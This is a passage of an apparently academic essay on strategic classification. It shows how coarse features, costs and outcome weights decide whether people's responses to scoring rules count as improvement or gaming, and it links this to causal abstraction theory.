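The usual definition of a cause allows a verdict to change with the choice of variables. In James Woodward's account, which the philosopher Eberhardt quotes, one variable is a direct cause of another only relative to a set of variables. An intervention on the first must be able to change the second while other interventions hold everything else in the set fixed. Changing the set changes what is held fixed, so it can also change whether the first variable counts as a direct cause.

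Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows that interventions are also relative to the choice of variables. He describes two particles that do not affect each other. Suppose their positions are 2 and 3. One can describe the same system with C, which is twice the first position plus the second, and D, which is the first position plus twice the second, so C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes only one position, but it changes both C (to 3) and D (to 6). Conversely, changing C without changing D requires moving both particles.

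Spirtes sees some force in the argument that the positions are the real variables and C and D are artificial, since particles occupy separate places. But he doesn't think the argument helps in most fields where people look for causes. GDP and inflation do not occupy separate places, and neither do IQ and a personality trait. We also don't usually know in advance which variable a new law, drug or therapy will change. One drug might lower LDL, while another might lower total cholesterol without changing the difference between the two kinds.

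The hiring example is similar. Patches and trivial edits seem the natural pair of variables when an applicant can add one without changing the number of the other. But if she has time for exactly ten contributions a month, and both kinds take equally long, each spelling correction means one fewer patch. The −0.5 in the second row then describes her choice better than the 0 in the first.

In another example from Spirtes, A and B are unrelated yes-or-no variables, and C records whether they differ. Any two of these variables determine the third, so C can be changed either by changing B while A stays fixed or by changing A while B stays fixed. Since C is defined symmetrically in terms of A and B, nothing about C favours one way of changing it over the other.

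A scoring rule could easily contain such a feature. For example, a bank might reward loan applicants when the income band on their form matches the one in their tax record, to encourage truthful forms. An applicant with a low income has written "high" on the form, while her tax record correctly shows "low". If the bank's features are the match and the tax record, she can change only the match by correcting the form, which is improvement. If its features are the match and the income band on the form, she can change only the match by getting the tax record falsified, which is gaming.

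### When the outcome is coarse

The outcome can be a combination as well. In Spirtes and Scheines's example, HDL affects both heart disease and Disease 1. For a person with low LDL, raising HDL from low to high lowers the probability of heart disease from .4 to .1 and raises the probability of Disease 1 from .2 to .9. Suppose the insurer combines the two illnesses into one measure of risk, giving weight w to heart disease and 1 − w to Disease 1. Raising HDL then changes the combined risk by

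−.3w + .7(1 − w) = .7 − w.

The combined risk falls if w is above .7 and rises if it is below. With a weight of .8 on heart disease, the person improves her health by .1. With equal weights she makes it worse by .2, and if the insurer's score rewards high HDL, she is gaming it. (The weights are invented, and the probabilities are Spirtes and Scheines's.)

Raising HDL lowers the probability of heart disease more for a person with high LDL, from .8 to .3, so a weight above about .58 is enough to make it an improvement. At a weight of .65, the same action is an improvement for her but harmful for the person with low LDL.

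This reversal differs from the earlier ones because better measurement doesn't remove it. HDL has no parts in this example, everyone raises it in the same way, and all the effects are known. The verdict still depends on how bad one illness is compared with the other, which no causal model can determine.

Lending raises the same difficulty. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) describe a person who is thinking of changing jobs to get better health insurance. A lender has just refused them credit and advised them to increase their length of employment. Staying in their current job would help them get the loan but would mean giving up the better insurance. If staying also makes them more likely to repay, a lender that counts only repayment will see an improvement, but someone who also counts the applicant's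 health may not.

Góis and colleagues prove that a weight of this kind can decide the verdict on a whole rule. They ask whether loan applicants are better off when a bank starts to anticipate how they will adapt. An applicant gains δ from approval, pays the cost of any changes, and loses a further δ₂ if the bank approves a loan that they fail to repay. When δ₂ is zero, applicants lose on average, because under the conditions of the proof the new classifier approves fewer of them. They gain only if δ₂ exceeds a threshold. Some who would have gamed their way into a loan they couldn't afford now improve instead, and others avoid default because the bank refuses them. Both cases compare the same two classifiers and differ only in the weight on default.

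### Does the verdict belong to the action?

One could object that the examples of merging and redefining contain no real reversal. Lowering LDL is good for the customer regardless of what the insurer records, and writing a patch raises skill by half a point in every row of the table above. On this view, it is actions that count as improvement or gaming, features are only a way of keeping track, and someone who judged actions would never have to reverse a verdict.

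This is largely right as a claim about people. It does not help with coarse outcomes, where the verdict still depends on the weights even though the action stays the same. But to find out whether a particular customer improved her health, we should ask what she did rather than rely on her total cholesterol.

A scoring rule, however, is a function of features. To reward only the customers who lower LDL, the insurer has to measure LDL, which means changing the features. The choice of features therefore determines which actions a rule can treat differently.

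Rule designers also sort features rather than actions, as Miller and colleagues say they must, and the theorems of Góis and colleagues cover classifiers restricted to causal features. Designers can't follow this advice for the total number of contributions without first choosing a row of the table. A defender of the objection could say that the advice was never meant for such features, but then designers need a way to recognise them, and many features used in scoring rules are totals, averages or ratios.

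The formal theory cannot represent the objector's distinction either. In the model of Miller and colleagues, an action a is an amount added to the features. If the company records only the total, an applicant who writes ten patches and one who corrects ten spelling mistakes have both taken the action a = 10, which has one cost and one resulting distribution of skill. One could extend the model by listing real activities and how each one changes the features. Miller and colleagues mention work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that starts from kinds of effort in roughly this way, but it assumes that the evaluator already knows which kinds lead to improvement.

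Actions can also be described as coarsely as features. "Taking a drug that lowers LDL" includes taking torcetrapib, which lowered LDL but was followed by more deaths than placebo, even though the description suggests a good effect. "Writing a patch" covers both solving a difficult problem and copying someone else's solution. To give stable verdicts, the objector has to describe actions finely enough that each has a single effect on the outcome, which is the same requirement that caused problems for features.

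### Feature changes that match no single action

Barocas and colleagues came to this problem by studying how lenders explain refusals. American law requires a lender to give the main reasons, usually no more than four, such as insufficient income. Computer scientists have proposed counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what would have led to approval, such as an income $5,000 higher. Both kinds pick out a few features and leave the rest of the model hidden. Barocas and colleagues argue that the usefulness of these explanations depends on several rarely defended assumptions. The first is that a change in a feature corresponds clearly to an action in the world.

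A person told to reduce their number of credit lines can cancel a card, but a person told to raise their income can look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours. These ways of raising income take different amounts of time and affect other features differently.

Such advice can fail, as in this invented example. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to twice their years in their current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in her job for four years scores 48. The lender correctly tells her that she would have been approved with $2,000 more in income. She finds a job that pays $45,000, but this resets her years in the job to zero, and her score falls to 45. If she had stayed in her old job for another year, even without a raise, her score would have reached 50.

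In this case the applicant did what the explanation asked and still failed to qualify. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming, where people qualify without becoming better borrowers, as a special case of the same gap between features and actions. A lender who tells someone to change a feature often assumes the person will do it in the way the lender has in mind, when many other ways may be available.

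They say that preventing gaming requires predicting the outcome from features that belong directly to the mechanism that produces it. This requirement would exclude some bad features, such as the number of unread books in a pupil's home, but it isn't sufficient. In their own example, income surely belongs to the mechanism by which people repay loans, yet people can raise their income in several ways that need not affect repayment equally. They nearly admit this when they warn that the actions behind a feature change may not always be obvious.

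### How later models represent actions

Later research has taken up the call for causal features more readily than the warning about actions. One strand concerns recourse, or advice to a rejected person on how to get a better decision. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, a change in the decision, from improvement, a change in the underlying condition. Their example is a hospital that predicts from symptoms and other facts whether a visitor has Covid. Taking cough drops may get the visitor in by relieving the symptoms, but it doesn't affect whether they are infected, whereas vaccination can.

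They argue that recourse should aim at improvement, for the sake of both the institution and the people it advises. If an institution promises to honour advice that brings no improvement, it commits itself to wrong decisions. If it makes no promise, people may follow the advice and then find that the institution has updated its model. A real improvement will count under any accurate model.

Their method searches for the least burdensome action that gives a person at least a chosen probability of a good outcome. It considers only causes of the outcome and represents each action as an intervention that sets one or more features to new values. This works well for vaccination, which is close to being a single act. Suppose an insurer used the method to advise a customer with high HDL and high LDL. The feature is total cholesterol, and the target is an 80% chance of avoiding heart disease. Setting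 the total to Medium gives her a 90% chance if she lowers LDL and a 20% chance if she lowers HDL, so the intervention has no single probability to compare with the target.

The 2026 paper by Góis and colleagues has the same structure, since a rejected applicant finds the easiest change to the features that reverses the decision. Their example of a causal feature is income, which Barocas and colleagues also used to show that one change in a feature can correspond to several actions.

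The assumption matters for their results. They argue that a classifier restricted to causal features is robust because the relation between those features and the outcome stays the same however people adapt. With a coarse feature, that relation can change. In a population of 1,000 with Spirtes and Scheines's probabilities, 440 people have a Medium total, and about 268 of them (61%) have heart disease. Suppose the 80 people with a High total move to Medium to get the discount. If they all lower LDL, the rate of heart disease in the Medium group falls to about 53%. If they all lower HDL, it rises to about 64%. This doesn't refute the theorems, which assume a stable relation, but it means that a feature can cause the outcome without meeting that assumption.

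Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) address part of the problem in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*. They study a lender that recommends actions, sees how applicants change, and retrains its model on the result. They want to discourage responses such as opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. They represent an action as a list of numbers, one for each observable feature, and use a causal graph to determine how a change in one feature affects the others. This accounts for side effects like the one in the job-change example, provided the graph contains the right arrows.

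The model also distinguishes between ways of raising a feature when one of them works through another recorded feature. In the equations that generate the simulated loan applicants, education raises income, so studying for a degree and raising income directly are different actions. But the model treats all direct increases in income the same, so each additional unit adds 1.5 units of savings, whether it comes from a permanent promotion or a month of overtime.

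Their second dataset, which covers 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, contains a clear case of merging. To reduce the number of variables they combine several into a feature called BILL_PAY:

BILL_PAY = ½ × (average bill ÷ credit limit) + ½ × (average payment ÷ average bill).

The first half of BILL_PAY measures how much of their credit a client uses, and the second how much of the bill they pay off. In an invented example, a client has a credit limit of 100, an average bill of 50 and an average payment of 10, so her BILL_PAY is .25 + .10 = .35. If she triples her payments to 30, it rises to .25 + .30 = .55. If she keeps paying 10 and doubles her bill to 100, it rises to .50 + .05 = .55. The model therefore treats paying off more debt and running up more debt as the same action, with the same cost and the same effect on the outcome. The fitted score can't distinguish the two, whether it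 rewards a higher or a lower BILL_PAY.

The definition also conflicts with the causal graph. In the graph, the credit limit is a separate feature downstream of the others, so raising it directly does not change any of them. But the formula for BILL_PAY includes the limit, so doubling the limit from 100 to 200 lowers this client's BILL_PAY from .35 to .225. In the default settings for the Taiwan data, the credit limit is the easiest feature to change.

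## How costs decide which component people change

The verdict on the insurer's discount depended on q, the share of customers who earn it by lowering HDL, and so far q could take any value. The model of behaviour from the hiring example predicts how customers will choose to lower their total. A customer who best-responds earns the discount at the lowest cost, so q is the share of customers for whom lowering HDL costs less than lowering LDL. Under a scoring rule, the realisation distribution therefore depends on costs, and a change in costs can reverse a verdict.

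### The best response for a coarse feature

Suppose a coarse feature A is defined as a weighted sum of components A₁, …, Aₖ, with weights α₁, …, αₖ. The outcome Y is a weighted sum of the same components, plus noise, where the weights β₁, …, βₖ are the components' effects on Y. The rule awards w points for each unit of A, where w is positive. Changing component j by an amount aⱼ costs cⱼaⱼ²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before.

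A person chooses the changes that maximise her reward minus her costs:

w(α₁a₁ + … + αₖaₖ) − (c₁a₁² + … + cₖaₖ²)/2.

No term contains two different components, so she can decide about each one separately. A little more of component j earns wαⱼ per unit and costs cⱼaⱼ per unit. She stops when the two are equal, which gives

aⱼ = wαⱼ/cⱼ.

She changes a component more if it counts for more in the feature, and less if it costs more. Its effect on the outcome, βⱼ, plays no part in her decision because the rule doesn't pay for it. To find what happens to the outcome, we multiply each change by its βⱼ and add:

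change in Y = w(α₁β₁/c₁ + … + αₖβₖ/cₖ).

The feature rises by w(α₁²/c₁ + … + αₖ²/cₖ), which is always positive, so the score goes up. The response is improvement if the sum in the formula for Y is positive and gaming otherwise.

We can reuse the example of counting open-source contributions, with new numbers. Each patch and each trivial edit adds one to the count, so α = (1, 1). Each patch raises skill by 2 points, and each trivial edit lowers it by 1 because it takes time the applicant would have spent practising, so β = (2, −1).

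| Cost of patches (c₁) | Cost of edits (c₂) | Patches added | Edits added | Rise in the count | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | w | w | 2w | +w |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25w | w | 1.25w | −0.5w |
| 1 | 0.25 | w | 4w | 5w | −2w |

When patches and trivial edits cost the same, half of the new contributions are patches and skill rises by 1 for each unit of w. When patches become four times as costly, perhaps because volunteers have already fixed all the simple faults, only a fifth of the new contributions are patches and skill falls by 0.5. The verdict reverses even though the company still counts the same thing, patches still build skill and trivial edits still waste time. In general, skill rises only if c₁ is less than twice c₂.

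The size of the reward, w, multiplies the whole sum, so it can't change the sum's sign. If a company noticed skill falling and paid more for contributions, skill would fall faster.

Costs can reverse the verdict only if the feature rewards some changes that help and others that harm. If αⱼβⱼ is positive for every component, the sum is positive whatever the costs. The company could ensure this by recording patches and trivial edits separately and weighting each by its effect on skill, which means rewarding patches and penalising edits. The sum then becomes β₁²/c₁ + β₂²/c₂, which is always positive. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that a rule weighting every feature by its true effect leaves no group worse off if people know the rule. To write such a rule, the company has to know the effects but not the costs.

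### All or nothing

The quadratic cost is convenient, but it also affects how many features people change. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025) study people who need to raise their score by a fixed amount at the lowest cost. If the cost of changing each feature is proportional to the size of the change, a person can minimise her cost by changing only the feature that adds most to the score per unit of cost. If costs favour spreading effort, as the quadratic cost does, she changes every feature that helps raise the score.

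This difference can decide the verdict. Suppose c₁ is 1.5 and c₂ is 1. With quadratic costs, applicants make some edits of each kind, and skill rises by 2/1.5 − 1, or about a third of a point, for each unit of w. With proportional costs, they make only trivial edits, because those cost less, and skill falls. So one has to know both which component costs less to change and how fast the costs rise as people change more.

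Efthymiou and colleagues apply their model to cholesterol, which patients can lower by eating better and drinking less or by taking statins. They assume a doctor would prefer the lifestyle changes, because statins may have significant side effects. With proportional costs, patients are sure to choose a lifestyle change if one lowers their risk score more per unit of cost than statins do. If the cost of statins fell far enough, patients would switch to them completely. This wouldn't be gaming, since in the model lower cholesterol reduces the risk of heart disease however patients achieve it. The model therefore treats the objection to statins as the doctor's preference, not as an effect on the outcome.

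### What a cheap new manipulation does

The last row of the table shows what could happen if someone released a tool that let people make trivial edits with a quarter of the effort. Counting contributions, which raised skill by w before the tool, would now lower it by 2w. The count would rise by 5w instead of 2w, so a company that watched only the count would think its rule had become more effective.

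An entirely new manipulation adds a term αⱼβⱼ/cⱼ to the sum, and if cⱼ is small, that term can outweigh all the others. Suppose patients could raise their HDL only by exercising, which protects the heart in other ways. A risk score that rewarded high HDL would then bring improvement even if HDL itself had no effect on the heart. If a cheap pill then became available that raised HDL and did nothing else, many patients would game the same score. A preparation course can similarly lead students to game a test, as a later section discusses. A new manipulation can also be beneficial, as when a tool that makes patches easier to write helps improve skill.

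A real example is a writing tool on Freelancer.com, a large online market for short-term work where workers apply for jobs with a short cover letter. On 19 April 2023 the company launched its AI Bid Writer, which writes a letter tailored to the job post in one click. Members on the more expensive plans could use it at no extra charge, and employers couldn't see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed about 5.8 million applications from the months before and after the launch. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post.

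Tailoring is a coarse feature because a worker can tailor a letter either by studying the job and explaining how she would do it or by pressing a button. Before the tool's launch, employers were more likely to call back workers whose letters were tailored. Afterwards, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and the correlation with job offers became negative. Employers instead put more weight on workers' records on the platform. The correlation with callbacks also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't distinguish them from letters written with it.

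OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so the Bid Writer may not have caused all of this decline. Cui and colleagues also measured how employers reacted to tailoring, not whether tailored letters still came from better workers. Employers would still have had good reason to lose confidence in tailoring. The tool helped least those who already wrote well-tailored letters, which narrowed the differences between workers, and most people submitted its drafts with little or no editing. Those who did edit seem to have benefited. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer on a draft, her chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, about two thirds of the average offer rate for letters written with the tool.

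Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, use data from the same platform to simulate an extreme case in which written applications give no information about ability. Their model predicts that employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages during the months they studied, though they warn that their results may not capture long-term effects.

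### When one change makes another cheaper

The derivation above assumed that the cost of changing one component doesn't depend on the others. Miller and colleagues drop this assumption in an example where a rule that uses only a non-causal feature still brings improvement. It has three variables, which we can read as hours of study (X), skill (Y) and number of contributions (Z):

X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y, Z := Y + U_Z.

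Study builds skill, and skilled people contribute more, but contributing doesn't build skill. The company scores applicants on Z alone.

Applicants can change both X and Z, by amounts a_X and a_Z, at a cost of

½(C₁₁a_X² + 2C₁₂a_Xa_Z + C₂₂a_Z²).

The middle term is new. If C₁₂ is negative, doing both activities together costs less than doing each separately, and economists call them complements. Miller and colleagues take the idea from Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a study of contracts for people who have several tasks or one task with several dimensions.

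At the best response, the last bit of each activity again costs what it earns. Studying earns nothing directly, so C₁₁a_X + C₁₂a_Z = 0. Each contribution earns one point, so C₁₂a_X + C₂₂a_Z = 1. Miller and colleagues scale the costs so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1, which gives a_X = −C₁₂ and a_Z = C₁₁. Skill rises by the same amount as study, so I(f) = −C₁₂.

Suppose C₁₁ = 1, C₂₂ = 2 and C₁₂ = −1. One unit of contributions alone costs 1, but adding one unit of study lowers the total cost to 0.5. This might happen if studying a programming language makes it much easier to contribute code in it. Applicants then study one unit more, and skill rises by 1. If C₁₂ is +1 instead, perhaps because both activities take up the same evenings, applicants study one unit less to make room for contributions, and skill falls by 1. If C₁₂ is 0, they don't change how much they study, and skill stays the same. The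 rule and the causal graph are the same in all three cases.

People can respond to the same rule in opposite directions if their costs of changing different features are linked differently. Bechavod and colleagues construct an example with two groups and two features, of which only the second affects the outcome. The first group can easily move the features in opposite directions, while the second can easily move them together. The decision-maker chooses the rule that produces the greatest total improvement, and this rule rewards people for lowering the first feature and raising the second. Members of the second group have to infer the rule from their friends' scores, and they learn only the part about the first feature. They lower that feature, and the second falls with it. The first group's outcome rises about thirteen times as much as the second group's falls, so the rule improves outcomes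 on average but leaves the second group worse off.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that such a rule can't harm either group if the groups' costs are proportional, meaning that one group's cost for every change is the same multiple of the other's. This holds even if the groups know different things about the rule. Different relative costs are therefore a more serious problem for a group than finding every change harder by the same factor.

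### Actions that also change what nobody measures

An action can change several things at once even when the costs aren't linked. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020), in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression*, describe a car insurer that knows whether its customers own a car, drive a minivan and have a motorcycle licence. It doesn't know how defensively they drive. In the example, only the licence and defensive driving reduce the expected cost of accidents, by one unit each. Customers can do two things:

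- Buying a car makes them car owners and, because they want to protect their investment, raises defensive driving by 2.
- Learning to ride a motorcycle gives them the licence but also makes them more reckless, which lowers defensive driving by 2.

If the insurer rewards the licence, a causal feature, customers learn to ride and the outcome changes by 1 − 2 = −1. If it rewards car ownership, a non-causal feature, customers buy cars and the outcome improves by 2. An insurer that followed the advice to use only causal features would reward the licence and end up with more accidents.

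The licence does reduce accidents if defensive driving is held fixed, but customers can't get a licence without changing how defensively they drive. The insurer cares about the effect of the whole action, including any change in the driving it doesn't measure. Total cholesterol was ambiguous because it has components, but a feature without components, such as the licence, can raise the same difficulty when the ways of changing it have different side effects.

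Shavit and colleagues show that a decision-maker can find the best rule without knowing these side effects. The decision-maker announces a different rule to each of several groups, waits for people to respond and compares the average outcomes. The method assumes that costs are quadratic and that everyone responds to a given rule in the same way. Because the responses reflect current costs, the decision-maker would have to repeat the process if someone invented a cheaper way to get a licence.

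### When a rule can induce the right effort

If costs lead people to change the wrong component, a designer might try to correct this by changing the rule. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out exactly when this is possible. In its model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, each of which raises one or more features. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort.

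Their example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Each unit of studying adds 2 to both marks. Each unit of cheating adds 3 to the test mark alone, and each unit of copying answers from the internet adds 3 to the homework mark alone. Suppose each mark rises in proportion to effort and counts for half of the grade. A unit of studying then adds 2 to the grade, while a unit of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so the student studies, even though studying is the less effective way to raise either mark by itself. Studying remains the best choice as long as neither mark counts for more than two thirds of the grade. If the test counts for 80%, a unit of cheating adds 2.4 to the grade, so the student cheats instead.

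Whether a rule can induce studying depends on how much effort it takes to replace studying with other actions. Suppose the student studies one unit less and makes up for it with the least effort, on any actions, that keeps every feature at least as high. Replacing what studying did for the test takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating, and replacing what it did for the homework takes 2/3 of a unit of copying. The total of 4/3 is more than the unit it replaces, so the student can't save effort by switching. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some replacement takes less effort than studying, no rule can induce any studying, provided that higher marks never reduce the grade. If none does, a suitable weighted sum of the features will induce the student to do nothing but study. A weighted sum can induce any effort that a more complicated rule can.

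This condition shows how much new cheating a course can withstand. If a chatbot raises the yield of copying from 3 to 5, the replacement takes 2/3 + 2/5, or about 1.07 units. The course can still induce studying, but the test must now count for between 60% and 67% of the grade. If the yield rises to 7, the replacement takes about 0.95 units, and no weights will induce studying.

The condition also shows how merging features limits the designer. Suppose the teacher receives only a combined mark in which the test counts for 80%. Any rule that rewards this single feature favours whichever action raises it most per unit of effort, which is cheating. The teacher can raise or lower the stakes, but she can't make studying the best choice, as she could if the two marks were recorded separately.

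Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how much each action adds to each feature. They leave to future work the case in which she has to learn people's costs.

### Recent models of people who can do both

Several papers from 2026 model people who choose between improving and gaming. Most of them still assume that the costs are known.

In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) give each person two ways to raise a feature, improvement and gaming. A unit of each raises the feature by the same amount, but only improvement raises the person's real ability. The feature is thus the sum of two components, one of which has no effect on the outcome. Gaming is cheaper, so everybody games in a single test. Huang and colleagues therefore study repeated tests, which people pass to reach higher levels with higher rewards. People have to game afresh for each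 test, but some of the ability they gain through improvement lasts until the next one.

Improvement has a lower effective cost when ability carries over between rounds. If a person values a reward in the next round at 0.9 of its value now and keeps 0.8 of her ability between rounds, each unit of improvement costs her 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28 of its nominal cost. She may then improve even if the nominal cost is three times that of gaming. If it is more than about 3.6 times, no series of tests will persuade her. Below that limit, her choice also depends on the pass marks. People may game a low pass mark because reaching the next level will itself raise their ability, and a very high one makes improvement too costly to sustain. Under mild conditions, a designer can choose a series of pass marks that takes people to any level by honest effort alone. To calculate these marks, the designer needs to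 know both unit costs, how patient people are and how quickly their ability fades.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) compares people who never game with people who never improve. The model creates the first type by making improvement cost less than gaming, and the second by making it cost more.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known cost per unit for each feature, and people in its model change only the most cost-effective one. It also assumes that no feature lowers the outcome, so responses can never make anyone less qualified. This rules out the reversal in the contributions example. Finally, it assumes that someone who changes her features acquires the same chance of a good outcome as people who already had those features. For total cholesterol, this would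 mean that a customer who moved from High to Medium took on the existing Medium group's 61% rate of heart disease, whichever component she lowered.

Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, drop the assumption that costs are fixed and known. They point out that manipulation costs change over time and depend on earlier decisions, so today's rule affects how much it will cost people to manipulate their features tomorrow. The designer in their model knows only a range of possible costs, which depends on her earlier rules, and looks for rules that perform well across that range. They find that a designer who accounts for this dependence faces less uncertainty and curbs gaming better over time. The Freelancer tool may be an example of this dependence. Employers rewarded tailored letters, which gave the company a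 reason to offer its paying members a low-cost way to produce them.

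## When a coarse variable has a single effect

Costs matter to a verdict only when different ways of changing a feature have different effects. Causal abstraction theory describes when the effects are the same. It gives conditions under which a coarse structural causal model, with variables such as total cholesterol, can replace a detailed one of the same system, with variables such as HDL and LDL.

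*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) gives the basic requirement that intervening and then abstracting must produce the same result as abstracting and then intervening. Suppose a drug lowers LDL. We can simulate the drug in the detailed model and then compute total cholesterol and heart disease from the result. Or we can translate the drug's effect into a change in total cholesterol and then use the coarse model to predict heart disease. The coarse model is safe to use if both routes lead to the same prediction for every manipulation.

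Researchers have made this idea precise in several ways. Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that there is still no consensus on which definition suits which situation. The definitions differ mainly in which manipulations they cover and in whether the two routes must agree for each person or only on average.

### Exact transformations

Much of the later work builds on a definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017). The paper adds a list of available manipulations, which abstraction theorists call allowed interventions, to the structural causal model. In one example, a room has two light bulbs and a window without curtains, and nobody can reach the light switch. The list then contains doing nothing, removing either bulb and removing both, but not switching a bulb on.

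Let τ be the aggregation map, which computes the coarse variables from the detailed ones. A second map, ω, pairs each manipulation i in the detailed model with a manipulation ω(i) in the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every available manipulation i,

τ(P^do(i)) = Q^do(ω(i)).

P^do(i) is the probability distribution of the detailed variables after intervention i, and τ turns it into a distribution of the coarse variables. Q^do(ω(i)) is the distribution that the coarse model predicts. The list of interventions usually includes doing nothing, so the two models must also agree about people whom nobody has manipulated.

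The map ω must meet two further conditions. Every manipulation in the coarse model must correspond to at least one in the detailed model, so that the coarse model contains only manipulations that someone can carry out. The map must also preserve order, which means that if one manipulation can be made by adding something to another, the same must hold for their coarse counterparts.

An example adapted from Rubenstein and colleagues shows why order matters. Suppose an applicant has one patch and a varying number of trivial edits. Deleting her edits leaves a total of 1, and deleting her patch as well leaves 0. In the detailed model, the second deletion adds to the first. In the coarse model, the first deletion sets the total to 1 and the second sets it to 0, so the second has to undo the first. The coarse model predicts each result correctly but wrongly implies that the two deletions conflict.

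Total cholesterol fails the main equation. In Spirtes and Scheines's first version of the example, making HDL high and LDL low leads to a .1 probability of heart disease, and making HDL low and LDL high leads to .8. After either manipulation, everyone's total is Medium, while some people have heart disease and others don't. Only do(total = Medium) has that result in the coarse model, so ω must pair both detailed manipulations with it. The equation then requires the probability of heart disease under do(total = Medium) to be both .1 and .8, which no coarse model can satisfy. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that ambiguous manipulations in general come from using an inexact transformation in this way.

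In the version where only the total matters, both probabilities are .3, and the coarse model is an exact transformation as long as each available manipulation sets both HDL and LDL. It would no longer be exact if the manipulations included a drug that makes HDL high and leaves LDL unchanged. If everyone took the drug, the total would be Medium for the 60% with low LDL and High for the other 40%, and no manipulation that sets the total to a single value produces that distribution. This failure is less serious because heart disease still depends only on the total. A coarse model could represent the drug if its manipulations could shift the distribution of the total as well as fix its value.

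### τ-abstraction and strong τ-abstraction

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue that exact transformations are too permissive. One problem is that equal probabilities can hide differences between people. Suppose 30 people in 100 develop heart disease at a Medium total if HDL is the high component, and a different 30 develop it if LDL is. The rate is .3 either way, so the coarse model can be an exact transformation, even though for 60 people the effect of a Medium total depends on how they reach it. Beckers and Halpern give a more extreme example, in which two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other because each has only one state with positive probability and no manipulation except doing nothing.

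They respond by requiring the two models to agree for every probability distribution over background conditions. This rules out the case of the 60 people. If 50 were of one type and 10 of the other, the two ways of reaching a Medium total would lead to different rates, and the coarse model would be wrong about at least one of them.

The other problem is that the modeller can choose ω freely. Beckers and Halpern describe two models with the same two yes-or-no variables, which we can read as contributing to open-source projects and being skilled. In the first model, contributing builds skill, and people can change only whether they contribute. In the second, neither variable affects the other, but every available manipulation sets both to the same value. If ω pairs "contribute" in the first model with "contribute and become skilled" in the second, each model counts as an exact transformation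 of the other, whatever the distribution of background conditions. Yet contributing is improvement only in the first model, because in the second it has no effect on skill. A definition that treats these models as equivalent is of little use for telling improvement from gaming.

Beckers and Halpern therefore compute ω from τ. To find the counterpart of a detailed manipulation, list every detailed state that is compatible with it and apply τ to each one. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states compatible with some coarse manipulation, that manipulation is the counterpart. If not, the detailed manipulation has no counterpart. In symbols, let Rst(x) be the set of all states in which the manipulated variables X have the values x. Then

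ω_τ(do(X = x)) = do(Y = y) if τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y).

For example, making HDL high and LDL low is compatible with two detailed states, one with heart disease and one without. Applying τ to them gives a Medium total with heart disease and a Medium total without it. These are exactly the states compatible with do(total = Medium), so do(total = Medium) is the counterpart. Making HDL low and LDL high has the same counterpart. Making HDL high without setting LDL has no counterpart, because it is compatible with a Medium or a High total but not a Low one, and no coarse manipulation leaves exactly those possibilities open.

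A coarse model N is a τ-abstraction of a detailed model M if it meets three conditions. Every coarse state must come from some detailed state. The coarse manipulations must be exactly the counterparts of the available detailed ones. And for every available manipulation i and all background conditions u, which we can think of as describing one person,

τ(M(u, i)) = N(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)).

M(u, i) is the state that person u ends up in after i, and τ_U translates her background conditions into those of the coarse model. τ_U must also reach every background condition in the coarse model. The equation contains no probabilities, so differences between people can't cancel out.

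Total cholesterol fails this equation too. Since the rate of heart disease is .8 after the first manipulation and .1 after the second, at least 70% of people must have heart disease after the first but not after the second. For each of these people, the left side of the equation is "Medium total, heart disease" after the first manipulation and "Medium total, no heart disease" after the second. The right side is the same both times, because both manipulations have the counterpart do(total = Medium).

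Under strong τ-abstraction, the modeller no longer chooses which manipulations to allow. Every coarse manipulation must have a detailed counterpart, and the coarse and detailed models must agree for every detailed manipulation that has a coarse counterpart. Total cholesterol would meet these conditions if each person's heart disease depended only on the total.

Beckers and Halpern use an example from physics to show that this requirement can be too strict. The detailed model contains an object's mass m, velocity v and height h, and the coarse model contains its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. If we set only the mass, any pair of energies is still possible at some velocity and height, so the rule above matches this manipulation with doing nothing in the coarse model. But doubling the mass of a moving object doubles its kinetic energy, so the energies are not a strong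 τ-abstraction. They are a τ-abstraction if we can only set mass, velocity and height together or do nothing, and Beckers and Halpern consider this version sensible and useful.

### The abstract invariance condition

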